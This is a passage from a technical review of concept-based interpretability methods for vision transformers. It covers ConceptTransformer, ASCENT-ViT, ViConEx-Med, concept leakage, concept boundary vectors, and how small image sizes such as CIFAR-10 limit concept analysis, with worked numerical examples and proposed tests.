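| Top ten by connection alone | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
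| Top ten by joint activity alone | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

In all three models, the final weights identified influential concepts better than either component alone, which is good evidence that the connections reflect more than co-occurrence. However, the best version needs image data, so the circuits don't come from the weights alone. The weights also belong to the transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate the transformer's MLPs. Attention appears in the circuits only indirectly, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

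They also use the circuits to search for shortcuts, which they define as concepts that are strongly connected to a class but rarely appear with it. In a supervised ViT, the search found "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds, both of which match earlier findings. This definition misses shortcuts that often appear with the class. If nearly every photograph of a ship shows the sea, "sea" is often active together with "ship", and the method would list it as a genuine cause.

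Finally, they tried to correct a CLIP-based classifier that relied on backgrounds to tell landbirds from waterbirds. They built circuits for training images with water and with land backgrounds, then removed the concepts that appeared in only one of the two. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, while the same procedure with two types of SAE reached 53% and 56%. Accuracy for landbirds on land fell slightly, from 98% to 95%.

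The results don't include accuracy for landbirds on water. Removing random active concepts lowered accuracy for waterbirds on land to 22% and raised it for landbirds on land to 100%, so an edit can shift the classifier towards one answer without correcting its use of the background. Landbirds on water should become easier to classify if the circuit edit removed the background's influence, but harder if it only made the classifier answer "waterbird" more often.

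## Transformers trained to classify through labelled concepts

Probes, factorisations and sparse autoencoders are methods for finding concepts in a trained network. The alternative is to build the concepts in, so that the network has to compute its class scores from them. Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues (2022) did this for transformers in *Attention-Based Interpretability with Concept Transformers*. Their ConceptTransformer replaces a network's classification head with an attention step between the image and a list of named concepts.

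### From attention to a class score

Each concept has a learned vector. The head turns every patch token into a query and every concept vector into a key and a value. The attention that patch p pays to concept c is

a(p, c) = softmax over concepts of (query of p · key of c) / √d

where d is the length of a query. Averaging a(p, c) over all patches gives one score per concept, g(c). The logit for class k is then

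logit(k) = Σ g(c) × b(c, k), summed over the concepts

The weight b(c, k) comes from the concept's value vector and is the same for every image.

Suppose that a network has to choose between "zebra" and "tiger" using the concepts "stripes" and "orange fur", and that an image has four patches. If the first patch's scaled dot products with the two keys are 2.2 and 0, its attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The other patches have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.5 and 0.5. The averages are the concept scores:

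| Concept | Score | Weight for zebra | Weight for tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.7 | 4 | 2 |
| Orange fur | 0.3 | 0 | 3 |
| Logit | | 2.8 | 2.3 |

The network therefore gives "zebra" a probability of 62%, and the table contains the whole calculation from concept scores to logits.

So far nothing makes the "stripes" score respond to stripes. The labels do that, through a second term in the training loss:

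loss = classification loss + λ‖A − H‖²

A is the table of attention weights, and H is the target table given by the labels, with high values where a patch shows a concept. For a concept without a location, such as the overall shape of a bird, a second copy of the head uses the [CLS] token instead of the patches.

### What "faithful by design" guarantees

Rigotti and colleagues prove that if a concept favours one class above all others, setting its score to zero lowers that class's probability. In the example, removing the "stripes" score leaves "zebra" with a logit of 0 and the other class with 0.9, so the probability of "zebra" falls from 62% to 29%. A post-hoc method such as TCAV has no such guarantee.

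The proof keeps the other concept scores fixed, which can't happen in a real image because each patch's attention weights sum to one. If the stripes disappeared and all the attention moved to "orange fur", the probability of "zebra" would be 5%. A concept's score can even rise while the probability of the class it favours falls. If "hooves" replaced "orange fur", with a weight of 1 for zebra and 0 for tiger, both concepts would favour zebra, but stripes would favour it more. If the score for "hooves" then rose from 0.3 to 0.7 and the score for stripes fell from 0.7 to 0.3, zebra's lead over tiger would fall from 1.7 to 1.3.

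The proof is also limited to a single attention head, while the experiments use several. The published code averages the heads' attention into one score per concept, so two images can have the same reported scores but different logits.

More importantly, the guarantee holds whatever the concepts are called, even with λ at zero, when the labels have no influence. The network can classify just as well when its concept scores don't match their names. Rigotti and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 5 on aPY, a set of about 14,000 photographs of objects with 64 attributes. The error in the concept scores fell from 0.246 at λ = 0 to 0.060 at λ = 5, but accuracy was 61.2% at both values.

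Concept supervision did seem to help on the bird photographs of CUB. A ConceptTransformer built on a vision transformer reached 88.0% accuracy when trained with 108 of the dataset's 312 attributes, compared with 76.9% without concept labels, though the paper's text gives a smaller gain of 8.2 points. Rigotti and colleagues also started with an empty image and added patches in order of their highest attention to any concept. The share of birds recognised reached half its maximum after 34 patches, compared with 60 when patches were added in random order. This suggests that the attended patches matter, but random order is easy to beat because most patches may not show the bird.

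### ASCENT-ViT: adding scale and position

Every patch in a vision transformer is the same size, while a beak may fill part of one patch and a wing may cover twenty. *ASCENT-ViT* adds a small convolutional network that describes the image on three grids, of 28 by 28, 14 by 14 and 7 by 7 positions. Each patch token then collects features from a few points around its own location on each grid. The network learns how far these points should lie from the patch. The token becomes

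new token = Norm(token + ψ × I × collected features)

where I is a learned vector and ψ sets how much the added features count. The new tokens go into a head much like ConceptTransformer's. The extra parts make up less than 3% of the model's parameters.

The paper tests this on CUB, aPY and three further datasets. AWA2 has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and KITS has scans of kidneys with tumours and cysts. Concept-MNIST adds the concepts "curved line" and "straight line" to the handwritten digits of MNIST. These are the results with ViT-Large, in per cent:

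| Dataset and measure | Concept bottleneck | ConceptTransformer head | ASCENT-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, accuracy | 81.0 | 86.3 | 87.3 |
| CUB, share of concept pixels found | – | 83.6 | 87.2 |
| AWA2, accuracy | 53.1 | 63.6 | 63.7 |
| AWA2, share of concept pixels found | – | 68.0 | 73.1 |
| KITS, pixels labelled correctly | – | 94.3 | 95.8 |
| Concept-MNIST, which digit | 93.8 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
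| Concept-MNIST, odd or even | 97.1 | 97.9 | 97.9 |
| aPY, accuracy | 81.1 | 81.3 | 81.9 |

The gain in accuracy over the ConceptTransformer head is clear only on CUB. The differences on KITS and aPY are smaller than the variation between training runs. The concept maps improved more, by four to five points on CUB and AWA2, though with the smaller ViT-Base the gains were 1.7 and 0.1 points. The score used for the maps doesn't penalise highlighting too much of the image. On aPY, the concept errors were almost identical, at 0.089 and 0.088.

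In an ablation on CUB, concept labels helped much less than Rigotti and colleagues reported. A plain ViT-Base reached 82.9%, the ConceptTransformer head raised this to 84.4%, and the full ASCENT-ViT reached 85.7%. Each figure comes from a single run.

*ASCENT-ViT* also tests whether a person can fix a wrong prediction by correcting the concepts. This worked more often with ASCENT-ViT than with a concept bottleneck model, and least often with the ConceptTransformer head alone. People could correct only concepts that describe the whole image, so they could not, for example, correct where the model located a wing.

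### ViConEx-Med: one token per concept

*ViConEx-Med* (Patrício, Teixeira and Neves, 2025) gives each concept its own tokens inside the transformer. The first layers process only the image patches. In the next layers, one text token per concept collects information from the patches. Each text token starts from a description that ChatGPT wrote and a medical model encoded. In the last layers, one learned visual token per concept also collects information from the patches. The model computes each concept's probability by averaging three scores, based on the visual tokens, the text tokens and the patches.

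Both kinds of token have attention maps that show which patches they drew on. The method adds the two maps for each concept, multiplies the result by a map of patch scores, and smooths it using the attention between patches. Training needs only labels for whole images, such as "this lesion contains blue-gray".

The table compares the full model with a plain ViT-Base on finding concepts (F1), and with the best of five earlier concept methods on locating them. The Dice score is F1 calculated over pixels:

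| Dataset | Test images | F1, plain ViT | F1, ViConEx-Med | Dice, best earlier method | Dice, ViConEx-Med |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 (skin) | 200 | 79.1 | 75.7 | 73.1 | 72.5 |
| Derm7pt (skin) | 320 | 68.5 | 67.7 | 76.0 | 78.6 |
| PH² (skin) | 21 | 77.9 | 76.6 | 71.6 | 77.2 |
| ISIC 2018 (skin) | 1,000 | 70.6 | 71.3 | 78.2 | 79.5 |
| DDR (retina) | 225 | 76.1 | 77.6 | 38.2 | 40.2 |
| SynSkin (synthetic skin) | 1,003 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 60.6 | 65.1 |

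The maps are better than those from the earlier methods on five of the six datasets, with little loss in detection performance. On PH², the AUC fell from 86.3 for the plain transformer to 59.9, but this dataset provides the weakest evidence because it has only 21 test images. Including the text tokens raised a combined score for detection and localisation by only 0.22% on average.

Unlike ConceptTransformer's attention, these maps are not terms in the model's output, so they need separate tests. When Patrício and colleagues removed the pixels the maps ranked highest, predictions fell further than with the closest competing method (0.39 against 0.53, where lower is better). They ran this test only on concepts the model had predicted correctly.

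ViConEx-Med also predicts only concepts. It can find blue-gray areas in a lesion but doesn't diagnose melanoma, so a doctor has to go from the concepts to a diagnosis, which is the step that ConceptTransformer's weights would explain.

### Leakage: scores that carry more than their labels

When a model does go on to predict a class, its concept scores can contain information about the class that the concept labels lack. This is concept leakage. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, measure it for each concept as

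leakage = max(0, [I(score; class) − I(label; class)] / H(class))

Here H is the number of bits needed to identify the class, and I is how many of those bits the score or the label provides.

Suppose there are four equally common bird species, so identifying a bird's species takes 2 bits, and two of the species have red wings. The true label "red wings" provides 1 bit. A network scores the red-winged species 0.9 and 0.7 for this concept, and the other two 0.3 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, its concept accuracy is perfect, but the exact score identifies the species and so provides 2 bits. The leakage is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

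On PartImageNet, which has only 40 part labels for 158 classes, Alshami and colleagues found the clearest case of models using information that the concept labels don't contain. A classifier given the true part labels reached about 12% accuracy. Bottlenecks that passed on yes-or-no concepts reached 9% to 10%, while those that passed on continuous values reached 71% to 75%, close to the 77% of an ordinary network. All the bottlenecks predicted the concepts with at least 98% accuracy. Most of the continuous models' accuracy must therefore come from the extra information.

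A score that averages leakage over individual concepts can miss information spread across many of them. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) therefore trains one classifier on groups of predicted concepts and another on the true labels, and compares their F1 scores.

The bottlenecks on PartImageNet used a ResNet-50, but ConceptTransformer's attention weights are continuous too. If a bird covers 40 of 196 patches, the other 156 supply 80% of the total attention behind the logits, and small shifts in their weights could encode the background. Results on Concept-MNIST also suggest that predictions can use information beyond the concept labels. If curved and straight lines were the only concepts, the four possible combinations of yes-or-no labels could identify only about 40% of the digits, but ASCENT-ViT identified 95.8%.

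*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test for leakage that would suit these transformers. The test retrains a model after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that the labels carry no information about the class. Any accuracy above chance must then come from leakage. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, but a bottleneck trained without human concept labels leaked strongly.

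*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that some leakage is necessary because real concept lists are almost never complete. With only 22 concepts on CUB, a bottleneck designed to prevent leakage was 47.6% accurate. Adding 500 unlabelled activations raised accuracy to 73.3%, and the model predicted the concepts about as well as before. Its training included a penalty for misclassifying an image after the concept scores were replaced with the true labels.

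With this penalty, the leaky model also used the concepts in much the same way as the strict model. For each class, an average of 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights were the same in both models, close to the 4.5 shared by two runs of the strict model. Without the penalty, the average was 2.0.

This is good evidence that leakage doesn't have to stop a model from using its concepts or a person from correcting them. But the 26-point gain comes from unnamed activations. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a partial explanation is still useful, which is fair for a doctor who wants to correct the model. A partial explanation is less useful to an auditor who suspects that the model uses the background, since the unnamed activations might contain background information.

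### Concepts read from the wrong place

A concept score may match its label but depend on something else in the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) found that concept predictors can depend on features outside the concept's region, even in datasets with no shortcut to learn.

Alshami and colleagues measured how much of a concept's heatmap fell inside the correct region, and found about 40% for CUB, 16% for PartImageNet and 5% for Pascal-Part. These numbers depend on the heatmap method (another gave 53% to 68% on CUB), and small parts also lower them. Their second test avoids heatmaps by using synthetic birds with one attribute changed. The models detected the new attribute only 28% to 34% of the time, which is below chance. They may have memorised which attributes go with each species instead of detecting the attribute itself.

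ConceptTransformer and ASCENT-ViT address this problem by training attention to match the correct locations. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) instead adds training losses meant to improve localisation, and uses concepts that GPT-4o wrote. Supervision makes the attention map correct, but the patch token at the beak may already hold information about the whole bird. To find out whether the "red beak" score depends on the beak, a researcher would have to recolour the beak and check whether the score falls.

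### The price of labels

Supervising attention requires labels that show where each concept appears, and these take even more work to produce than labels for whole images. For AWA2, the ASCENT-ViT researchers used a segmentation model to mark ten of the 85 concepts. Patrício and colleagues trained without masks but still made colour masks for three skin datasets to test their maps. They also generated the 10,015 SynSkin images with masks. Adding these images to the training data raised the Dice score on all three real datasets where they tried it, for example from 72.2 to 73.7 on HAM10000.

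Language models can propose concepts with much less work. Espinosa Zarlenga objects that this works only for concepts that people can put into words and that existing models already recognise, which often rules out specialised fields. Models built this way also tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, so their concept lists are probably incomplete.

### Questions about a transformer trained without concepts

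Suppose a hospital already uses a ViT-B/16 to detect melanoma and wants to know whether the model relies on rulers in the photographs. Training a ConceptTransformer on the same photographs produces a second network, which may use different evidence. The aPY experiment shows that this can happen even when two networks are similarly accurate.

The hospital could keep the original network fixed and train only a concept head on its tokens. Like a probe, that head could show that the tokens contain information about rulers, but the original head might not use that information. The hospital could still use the concept labels to fit concept vectors to the original network. To find out whether that network uses rulers, the hospital would have to change the network's activations, or remove the rulers from the photographs, and measure the change in the melanoma logit.

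## Concept vectors on MNIST and CIFAR-10: what small images allow

Researchers can most easily change a concept and measure the effect on a logit when they control both the images and the training. Small images help because networks train on them quickly. MNIST contains handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 6,000 in each of ten classes, such as "frog", "ship" and "truck". *Powerful Design of Small Vision Transformer on CIFAR10* (2025) recommends CIFAR-10 for checking new algorithms quickly.

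*Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) tests a new kind of concept vector on MNIST and CIFAR-10, first with a small convolutional network and then with a vision transformer.

### Vectors from the boundary between two classes

A relative CAV separates two concepts with a linear classifier fitted to all their images, whereas a concept boundary vector uses only the images of each concept that lie closest to the other concept. Walker finds the nearest neighbour of every activation in each set among the activations in the other set. A pair of neighbours counts as a boundary pair only if each member is the nearest neighbour of some activation in the other set.

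Suppose that a layer holds two numbers per image and the concepts are the digits 0 and 6:

| Image | Activation | Nearest image of the other digit |
|---|---|---|
| First 0 | (3, 0) | First 6 |
| Second 0 | (3, 9) | Second 6 |
| Third 0 | (8, 3) | Second 6 |
| First 6 | (0, 0) | First 0 |
| Second 6 | (0, 5) | Second 0 |
| Third 6 | (−4, 1) | First 0 |

The third 0 is not the nearest neighbour of any 6, and the third 6 is not the nearest neighbour of any 0, so neither forms a pair. That leaves two pairs, with differences of (3, 0) and (3, 4). Scaled to length 1, these become (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8).

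The concept boundary vector is the vector with the highest average cosine similarity to these differences. Walker finds it by optimisation, but if its length is fixed at 1, it is simply the average of the scaled differences, rescaled to length 1. In this example, it is (0.89, 0.45). The difference between the group averages, using all six images, points along (0.95, 0.32), about 8 degrees away. A concept boundary vector is therefore similar to an activation pattern, but it ignores images far from the boundary and gives every remaining pair the same weight.

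The description in the paper's text is a better guide to reproducing the method than the printed pseudocode, which would keep every pair found from the target class. Keeping them all doesn't fit Walker's report that the number of pairs falls in later layers.

To compare vectors, Walker uses the logit influence, which is the average concept sensitivity over the n images of the target class:

logit influence on class k = (1/n) × Σ ∇hₖ(aᵢ) · v

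Kim and colleagues counted only the signs of these sensitivities. Logit influence measures their strength, but a single extreme image can dominate it. The five zebra images in the earlier example, with a TCAV score of 0.8, would have a logit influence of 0.74. Raising the first sensitivity from 2.0 to 2,000 would raise the logit influence to about 400. Logit influence also doubles when the vector doubles in length, so it can be compared fairly only between vectors of the same length.

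### Digits as concepts

The MNIST network has two convolutional layers, a pooling layer, a linear layer with 64 outputs and a linear output layer. Walker treated each digit as a concept and recorded the 64 outputs for every correctly classified image. The ten digits form 90 directed pairs, such as "from 7 to 0".

In almost all cases, the concept boundary vector raised the target digit's logit more than the CAV did and lowered the source digit's logit more. When Walker moved the activations of 0s until the network classified them as 2s, the boundary vector needed smaller steps than the CAV. This was also true for 0s far from the boundary, so the advantage was not limited to the few images used to build the vector.

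The comparison leaves out the simple difference between average activations. Pahde and colleagues had already found that such differences follow the true effect of a concept more closely than a classifier's weights do. The boundary vector may therefore have performed better because it consists of differences between activations, not because those activations lie near the boundary. Boundary vectors did have less influence when the boundary between two digits had a more complicated shape, which is evidence that the boundary matters, but CAVs showed a weaker form of the same relationship.

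Walker also tested whether the vectors add up. Going from 3 to 2 and then from 2 to 1 should be like going straight from 3 to 1, and this worked more often with boundary vectors than with CAVs. For differences of averages, it works by definition:

(m₁ − m₂) + (m₂ − m₃) = m₁ − m₃

where m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the average activations of the three digits. Success on this test is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned a meaningful arithmetic of digits.

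Similarities between the vectors need the same caution. For both methods, the vectors from 3 to 8 and from 5 to 8 were similar. Both changes close the loops of an 8, which could explain the similarity, but the shared target alone would give these vectors a cosine similarity of 0.5 if the averages for the three digits were equally far apart. Boundary vectors varied more. Among those leading to 0, the vector from 7 was similar to the one from 9 but not to the one from 6.

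In the most convincing MNIST result, Walker searched for the small changes to images of 8s that moved their activations furthest along the vector from 8 to 0. Both kinds of vector responded negatively to ink in the centre of the image. The shapes of the digits predict this, since erasing the middle of an 8 leaves a 0.

### The same vectors in a transformer

For CIFAR-10, Walker used a ViT-B/16 and took the [CLS] vector at each layer. The ten classes again served as the concepts. According to its Hugging Face page, the model (*vit-base-patch16-224-in21k-finetuned-cifar10*) reached 97.88% accuracy after one pass through the training data.

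The training losses for the concept vectors fell with depth, which means the classes became easier to separate. This is expected, because the [CLS] vector starts out the same for every image, and by the last layer a linear head must be able to separate the classes almost perfectly.

The number of boundary pairs also fell with depth. Walker acknowledges that the vector might overfit when few pairs remain, but considers the falling number a useful sign of the boundary's shape. Boundary vectors matched the differences between the pairs better than CAVs did, especially in later layers. Part of this better match could come from the number of pairs alone, because the average of n perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of 1/√n with each of them, which is 0.1 for 100 pairs and 0.5 for four. Walker therefore also plotted the right comparison, the similarity that the method reaches on random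 directions.

Walker then measured the consistency error, the mismatch between a step along the concept vector at one layer and the corresponding step at a later layer. Between layers 10 and 11, boundary vectors usually had a lower error than CAVs. In the class pairs that Walker followed through the whole network, the error peaked at layers 5 and 6 and then fell to its minimum.

Walker suggests that the early layers organise images by high-level features, the middle layers disentangle finer details, and the late layers refine the result. Classifiers trained on each layer could tell the classes apart fairly well by layer 6, so the later layers seem to improve an existing separation.

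The rise in error may have a simpler explanation. Raghu and colleagues found that the [CLS] token passes through the first half of a vision transformer largely unchanged. If a layer barely changes the token, a step along a concept vector also reaches the next layer almost unchanged, so the error is small. The error would then grow around the middle of the network, where the token starts to change, whether or not the network is disentangling details.

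The peak may also come from the size of the steps. Walker scales each step to keep the changed activations realistic, but the formula makes the step as long as the average activation. Such a large step could produce activations unlike those of any real image, and the middle layers may just handle these worse. Repeating the measurement with small steps, and with random vectors for comparison, would show whether the peak has anything to do with the concepts.

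### A direction that may mean "green"

Unlike class labels, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) might show which features of a frog the network represents. Walker trained SAEs on the [CLS] vectors of a CIFAR-10 transformer. In layer 3, the images that activated the most common directions had few similarities, but in layer 11 they shared recognisable content.

One direction, number 1432, was similar to the CAV for "frog", and its top images suggested it might encode the frog's colour. This is more interesting than the CAV itself because it suggests a specific feature the network could use. But the same images could also share a background, a pose or the shape of a frog. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that looking at top images works only for features with a clear location in the image, which a direction in the [CLS] vector doesn't have.

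A researcher could easily test the colour hypothesis by changing the hue of the frogs to see whether the direction's strength falls, then showing the network a green truck to see whether it rises. Suppressing the direction and measuring the frog logit would show whether the classifier uses that direction.

The directions least similar to the CAV for "dog" responded to other animals. Walker took this as a sign that the model actively separates animals because they are easy to confuse. The pattern could also come from the classifier used to find the CAV. Cats and other similar animals are the hardest to tell apart from dogs, so the classifier's weights may point away from them even if the network doesn't actively separate these animals from dogs.

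In the published comparison using car and horse images, SAE directions were closer to boundary vectors than to CAVs at layers 6 and 11. However, all the cosine similarities were fairly low, so no direction closely matched a class.

### When the concept is the class

"Frog" raises the frog logit in any accurate network, whatever evidence the network uses. At the last layer, this follows from the correct predictions themselves. Let a₊ be the activation of a frog and a₋ that of a car, both correctly classified, and let w and b be the weights and constants of the linear head. Then

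w_frog · a₊ + b_frog > w_car · a₊ + b_car

w_frog · a₋ + b_frog < w_car · a₋ + b_car

Moving everything to the left and subtracting the second line from the first gives

(w_frog − w_car) · (a₊ − a₋) > 0

A step along the difference between the two activations therefore raises the frog logit relative to the car logit. Concept boundary vectors are averages of such differences, so they always have this property at a linear layer. A CAV can lack it, because the classifier's weights can point in a different direction. This may partly explain why boundary vectors did so well on MNIST, where at most one ReLU and a linear layer followed the activations.

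The result would be the same if the network recognised frogs by their eyes, by green skin or by the leaves around them. To tell these apart, an analyst needs concepts such as "green" or "leaves" and images in which they vary independently of the class. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have no labels for parts or textures. Even the curved and straight lines of Concept-MNIST follow almost directly from the digit.

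Other studies also use classes as concepts. For vision transformers, *From Concepts to Components* (2025) uses the classification head's weights for a class as the concept vector. This suits its aim of finding the attention modules associated with a label, but the vector would be useless for TCAV at the head. The sensitivity of the class logit would be wₖ · wₖ, the squared length of the weights. This is positive for every image, so every class would get a TCAV score of 1 for itself.

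*Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) trains concept bottlenecks on CLIP models, including a ViT-B/16, for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 32×32-pixel images. It uses a list of concepts from earlier work and adds a higher level of 161 concepts for the dataset's 20 superclasses. These concepts allow more informative explanations than a class name such as "frog", but CIFAR-100 labels only the classes and superclasses. To check a score for "whiskers", a researcher would first have to label the images for whiskers, which might not be visible at that size.

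### How much of the image fits in a patch

A standard 16-pixel patch covers a quarter of a 32-pixel image. Researchers therefore either use smaller patches or enlarge the image. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) uses 4-pixel patches on CIFAR, while *Motivation is Something You Need* (2026) enlarges the images to 224 pixels and keeps 16-pixel patches. The arithmetic is as follows:

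| Image and patch size | Grid | Patches | Original pixels per patch side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels, 16-pixel patches | 2 × 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 32 pixels, 4-pixel patches | 8 × 8 | 64 | 4 |
| 32 pixels enlarged to 224, 16-pixel patches | 14 × 14 | 196 | 2.3 |
| 32 pixels, 1-pixel patches | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 1 |

With four patches, a concept map can at best show which quarter of the image contains a frog. Enlarging the image gives a map of 196 patches, which looks as detailed as one for an ordinary photograph, but each patch covers only about five original pixels. Most of the patch's 768 colour values are interpolated from the roughly 16 colour values of those pixels and from neighbouring pixels.

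Such a map could still locate a whole frog, since a frog 20 pixels wide spans about nine patches. But an eye two pixels wide would fit inside one patch, and highlighting that patch would not show whether the eye, its outline or the skin beside it mattered. CIFAR also has no masks to check the map against.

Small images also limit the textures that a patch can show. A striped pattern needs at least two pixels per cycle, one for the dark stripe and one for the light one. In a CIFAR image enlarged sevenfold, the finest stripes therefore repeat every 14 pixels, or about once per patch. In an ordinary 224-pixel photograph, a patch could hold up to eight cycles. A patch token from an enlarged CIFAR image may contain only an edge or a blob of colour, and the network would have to combine several tokens to detect "striped". A CAV fitted to single tokens in an early layer would probably miss the texture,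 though this is inferred from the geometry, not from an experiment.

Experiments show that smaller patches help classification. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024), a small transformer reached 85.1% on CIFAR-100 when every pixel was a token and 83.6% with 2 by 2 pixel patches. *Scaling Laws in Patchification* (2025) also found that accuracy kept improving as patches shrank to single pixels, across several tasks and image sizes.

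The effect can be much larger when the patches start out large. In *Effect of Patch Size on Fine-Tuning Vision Transformers*, Dehghan, Woitek and Mahbod (2026) fine-tuned transformers on seven sets of medical images, including retinas and skin lesions, shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. Patches of 1, 2 or 4 pixels worked best on nearly all seven sets. The largest gain in balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, was 12.78 percentage points for 2-pixel patches over a single patch covering the whole image.

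These studies measured accuracy, not concept maps. Smaller patches should also allow finer maps, but attention can still spread information about a concept over the whole grid. Halving the patch size gives four times as many tokens, so the attention step needs about 16 times as much compute. This is often manageable for 32-pixel images.

### Shrinking the concept photographs

CIFAR has no concept sets, so an analyst might take photographs of stripes from Broden and shrink them to 32 pixels. Shrinking a photograph from 224 to 32 pixels removes any pattern that repeats more often than every 14 pixels. Stripes that repeat every 10 pixels would blur into grey or turn into broader stripes that were not in the original. The photographs would still be labelled "striped", but the CAV would capture whatever else they had in common.

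Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025), in *LR0.FM*, measured how much a model loses in this way. They shrank the images of 15 datasets, enlarged them again and classified them with models trained to match images and text. One of the datasets was the Describable Textures Dataset, the source of Broden's textures. For EVA-02-CLIP-B/16, a relative of CLIP, the average accuracy was:

| Size before enlarging | Accuracy |
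|---|---|
| 224 pixels (original) | 69.6% |
| 128 pixels | 68.8% |
| 64 pixels | 65.2% |
| 32 pixels | 53.5% |
| 16 pixels | 28.1% |

Most of the damage happened below 64 pixels, so Tiny ImageNet, whose images are 64 pixels wide, is a much safer choice than CIFAR for borrowed concept photographs. The wrong answers were often sensible, such as a bald eagle in place of a vulture, so the general kind of object seems to remain more recognizable than its details.

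Transformers kept more of their accuracy at low resolution than convolutional networks did. At 32 pixels, CLIP's ViT-B/16 kept an average of 53% of its original accuracy, compared with 33% for its ResNet-50. In EVA-02-CLIP-B/16, low resolution changed the early layers more than the deep ones. A concept vector from an early layer may therefore transfer poorly between sharp and blurry images, but Pathak and colleagues didn't test this because they didn't fit concept vectors.

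Sharpening the images after enlarging them doesn't solve the problem. At 32 pixels, all five sharpening methods in the main comparison lowered accuracy. The best reached 48.0%, compared with 51.2% for plain enlargement with the same image preparation.

An analyst also has to process the concept set and the negative set the same way. If the striped photographs are sharp and the negatives are enlarged CIFAR images, a linear classifier can separate them by sharpness alone. Shrinking both sets avoids this. To see how shrinking affects the CAVs, the analyst could fit each one twice, once with shrunken images and once with the originals. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) makes a similar comparison of accuracy by testing CLIP both on images reduced to 64 pixels and on images resized directly to 224. It also makes sense to look at the shrunken photographs, because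 if a person can't see the stripes, low probe accuracy reveals nothing about the network.

### Trained from scratch or fine-tuned

Walker's transformer did most of its learning before it was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Hugging Face's *Vision Transformer (base-sized model)* describes the original model, which was trained on 14 million images in 21,843 classes at 224 pixels. Fine-tuning then took 390 steps of 128 images each. The transformer's concept vectors for "frog" therefore probably reflect frogs and other animals from much larger photographs, as well as those in CIFAR-10.

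A transformer trained from scratch has seen only the small images, but it is usually less accurate. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, trained both kinds:

| Dataset | ViT-Tiny, from scratch | ViT-Base, pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.5% | 87.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 55.4% | 86.6% |

The gap overstates the benefit of pretraining because the second model is also larger. The comparison is even less fair for Tiny ImageNet, which *Vision Transformers in 2022* (2022) describes as a subset of ImageNet with 100,000 images and 200 classes. The pretrained model had therefore already learned those classes.

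The design of the transformer matters more without pretraining. *Efficient Training of Visual Transformers with Small Datasets* (2021) found a 30-point difference on CIFAR-10 between two designs, CvT and Swin, after 100 passes through the data. The designs performed much more alike on ImageNet. The starting weights also matter. Shinnick and colleagues raised a ViT-Tiny's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 68.5% to 72.0% by first training it on sequences of nested brackets, with no images.

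Small datasets don't always favour convolutional networks. *HAViT* (2026) reports 77.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a modified transformer and 76.6% for a ResNet-110. On Tiny ImageNet, its plain transformer reached 57.8%, compared with 53.3% for a ResNet-18 and 58.8% for a ResNet-56.

None of these results shows how the networks represent concepts. A less accurate network might lack a direction for "wheel", or it might have a good one and use it badly. Fitting vectors for the same concepts in two transformers of equal size, one trained from scratch and one fine-tuned, would separate the effect of pretraining from that of size. The fine-tuned model is usually more relevant to an auditor, since few people deploy a transformer trained only on CIFAR-10. The model trained from scratch is better for testing the method, because the researcher knows every image it was trained on.

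### Tests with a known answer

Small images make it practical to train many vision transformers. The CIFAR-10 transformer in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* has only 1.8 million parameters. *ProtoSeam* (2026) uses CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet because they are small enough for exhaustive comparisons but still leave room for better accuracy. A concept study on such images could therefore vary the layer, the token, the negative set and the random seed, any of which can change a TCAV score.

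A useful experiment would put a red square of 4 by 4 pixels on some of the ship images, aligned with the grid of a transformer that uses 4-pixel patches, so that the square fills exactly one of the 64 patches. The researcher could train three networks, with the square on none, half and all of the ships, then add the square to new images and measure the change in each network's ship logit. A concept method should reproduce that change. Logit influence should be higher in networks where the change is larger, and a concept map from an early layer should be brightest at the marked patch.

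The same set-up works for textures if the stripes are wide enough. Stripes two pixels wide repeat every four pixels, so each patch contains a full cycle. The researcher could add stripes to the ships in one network's training images and to the same number of randomly chosen images in another's. Only the first network could then use stripes to recognise ships. If a method gives "striped" the same score for "ship" in both networks, it is detecting that the pattern is present rather than whether the network uses it.

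A method that passes such a test could still fail on photographs, where a ruler or a patch of blue-gray skin varies in shape and appears alongside many other things. A failure would be more informative, because a red square in a fixed place is about as easy as a concept can be. The test could also show whether concept boundary vectors have any advantage. Adding the square to an image gives the true direction for that image, which a researcher could compare with the boundary vector, the CAV and the plain difference of averages.
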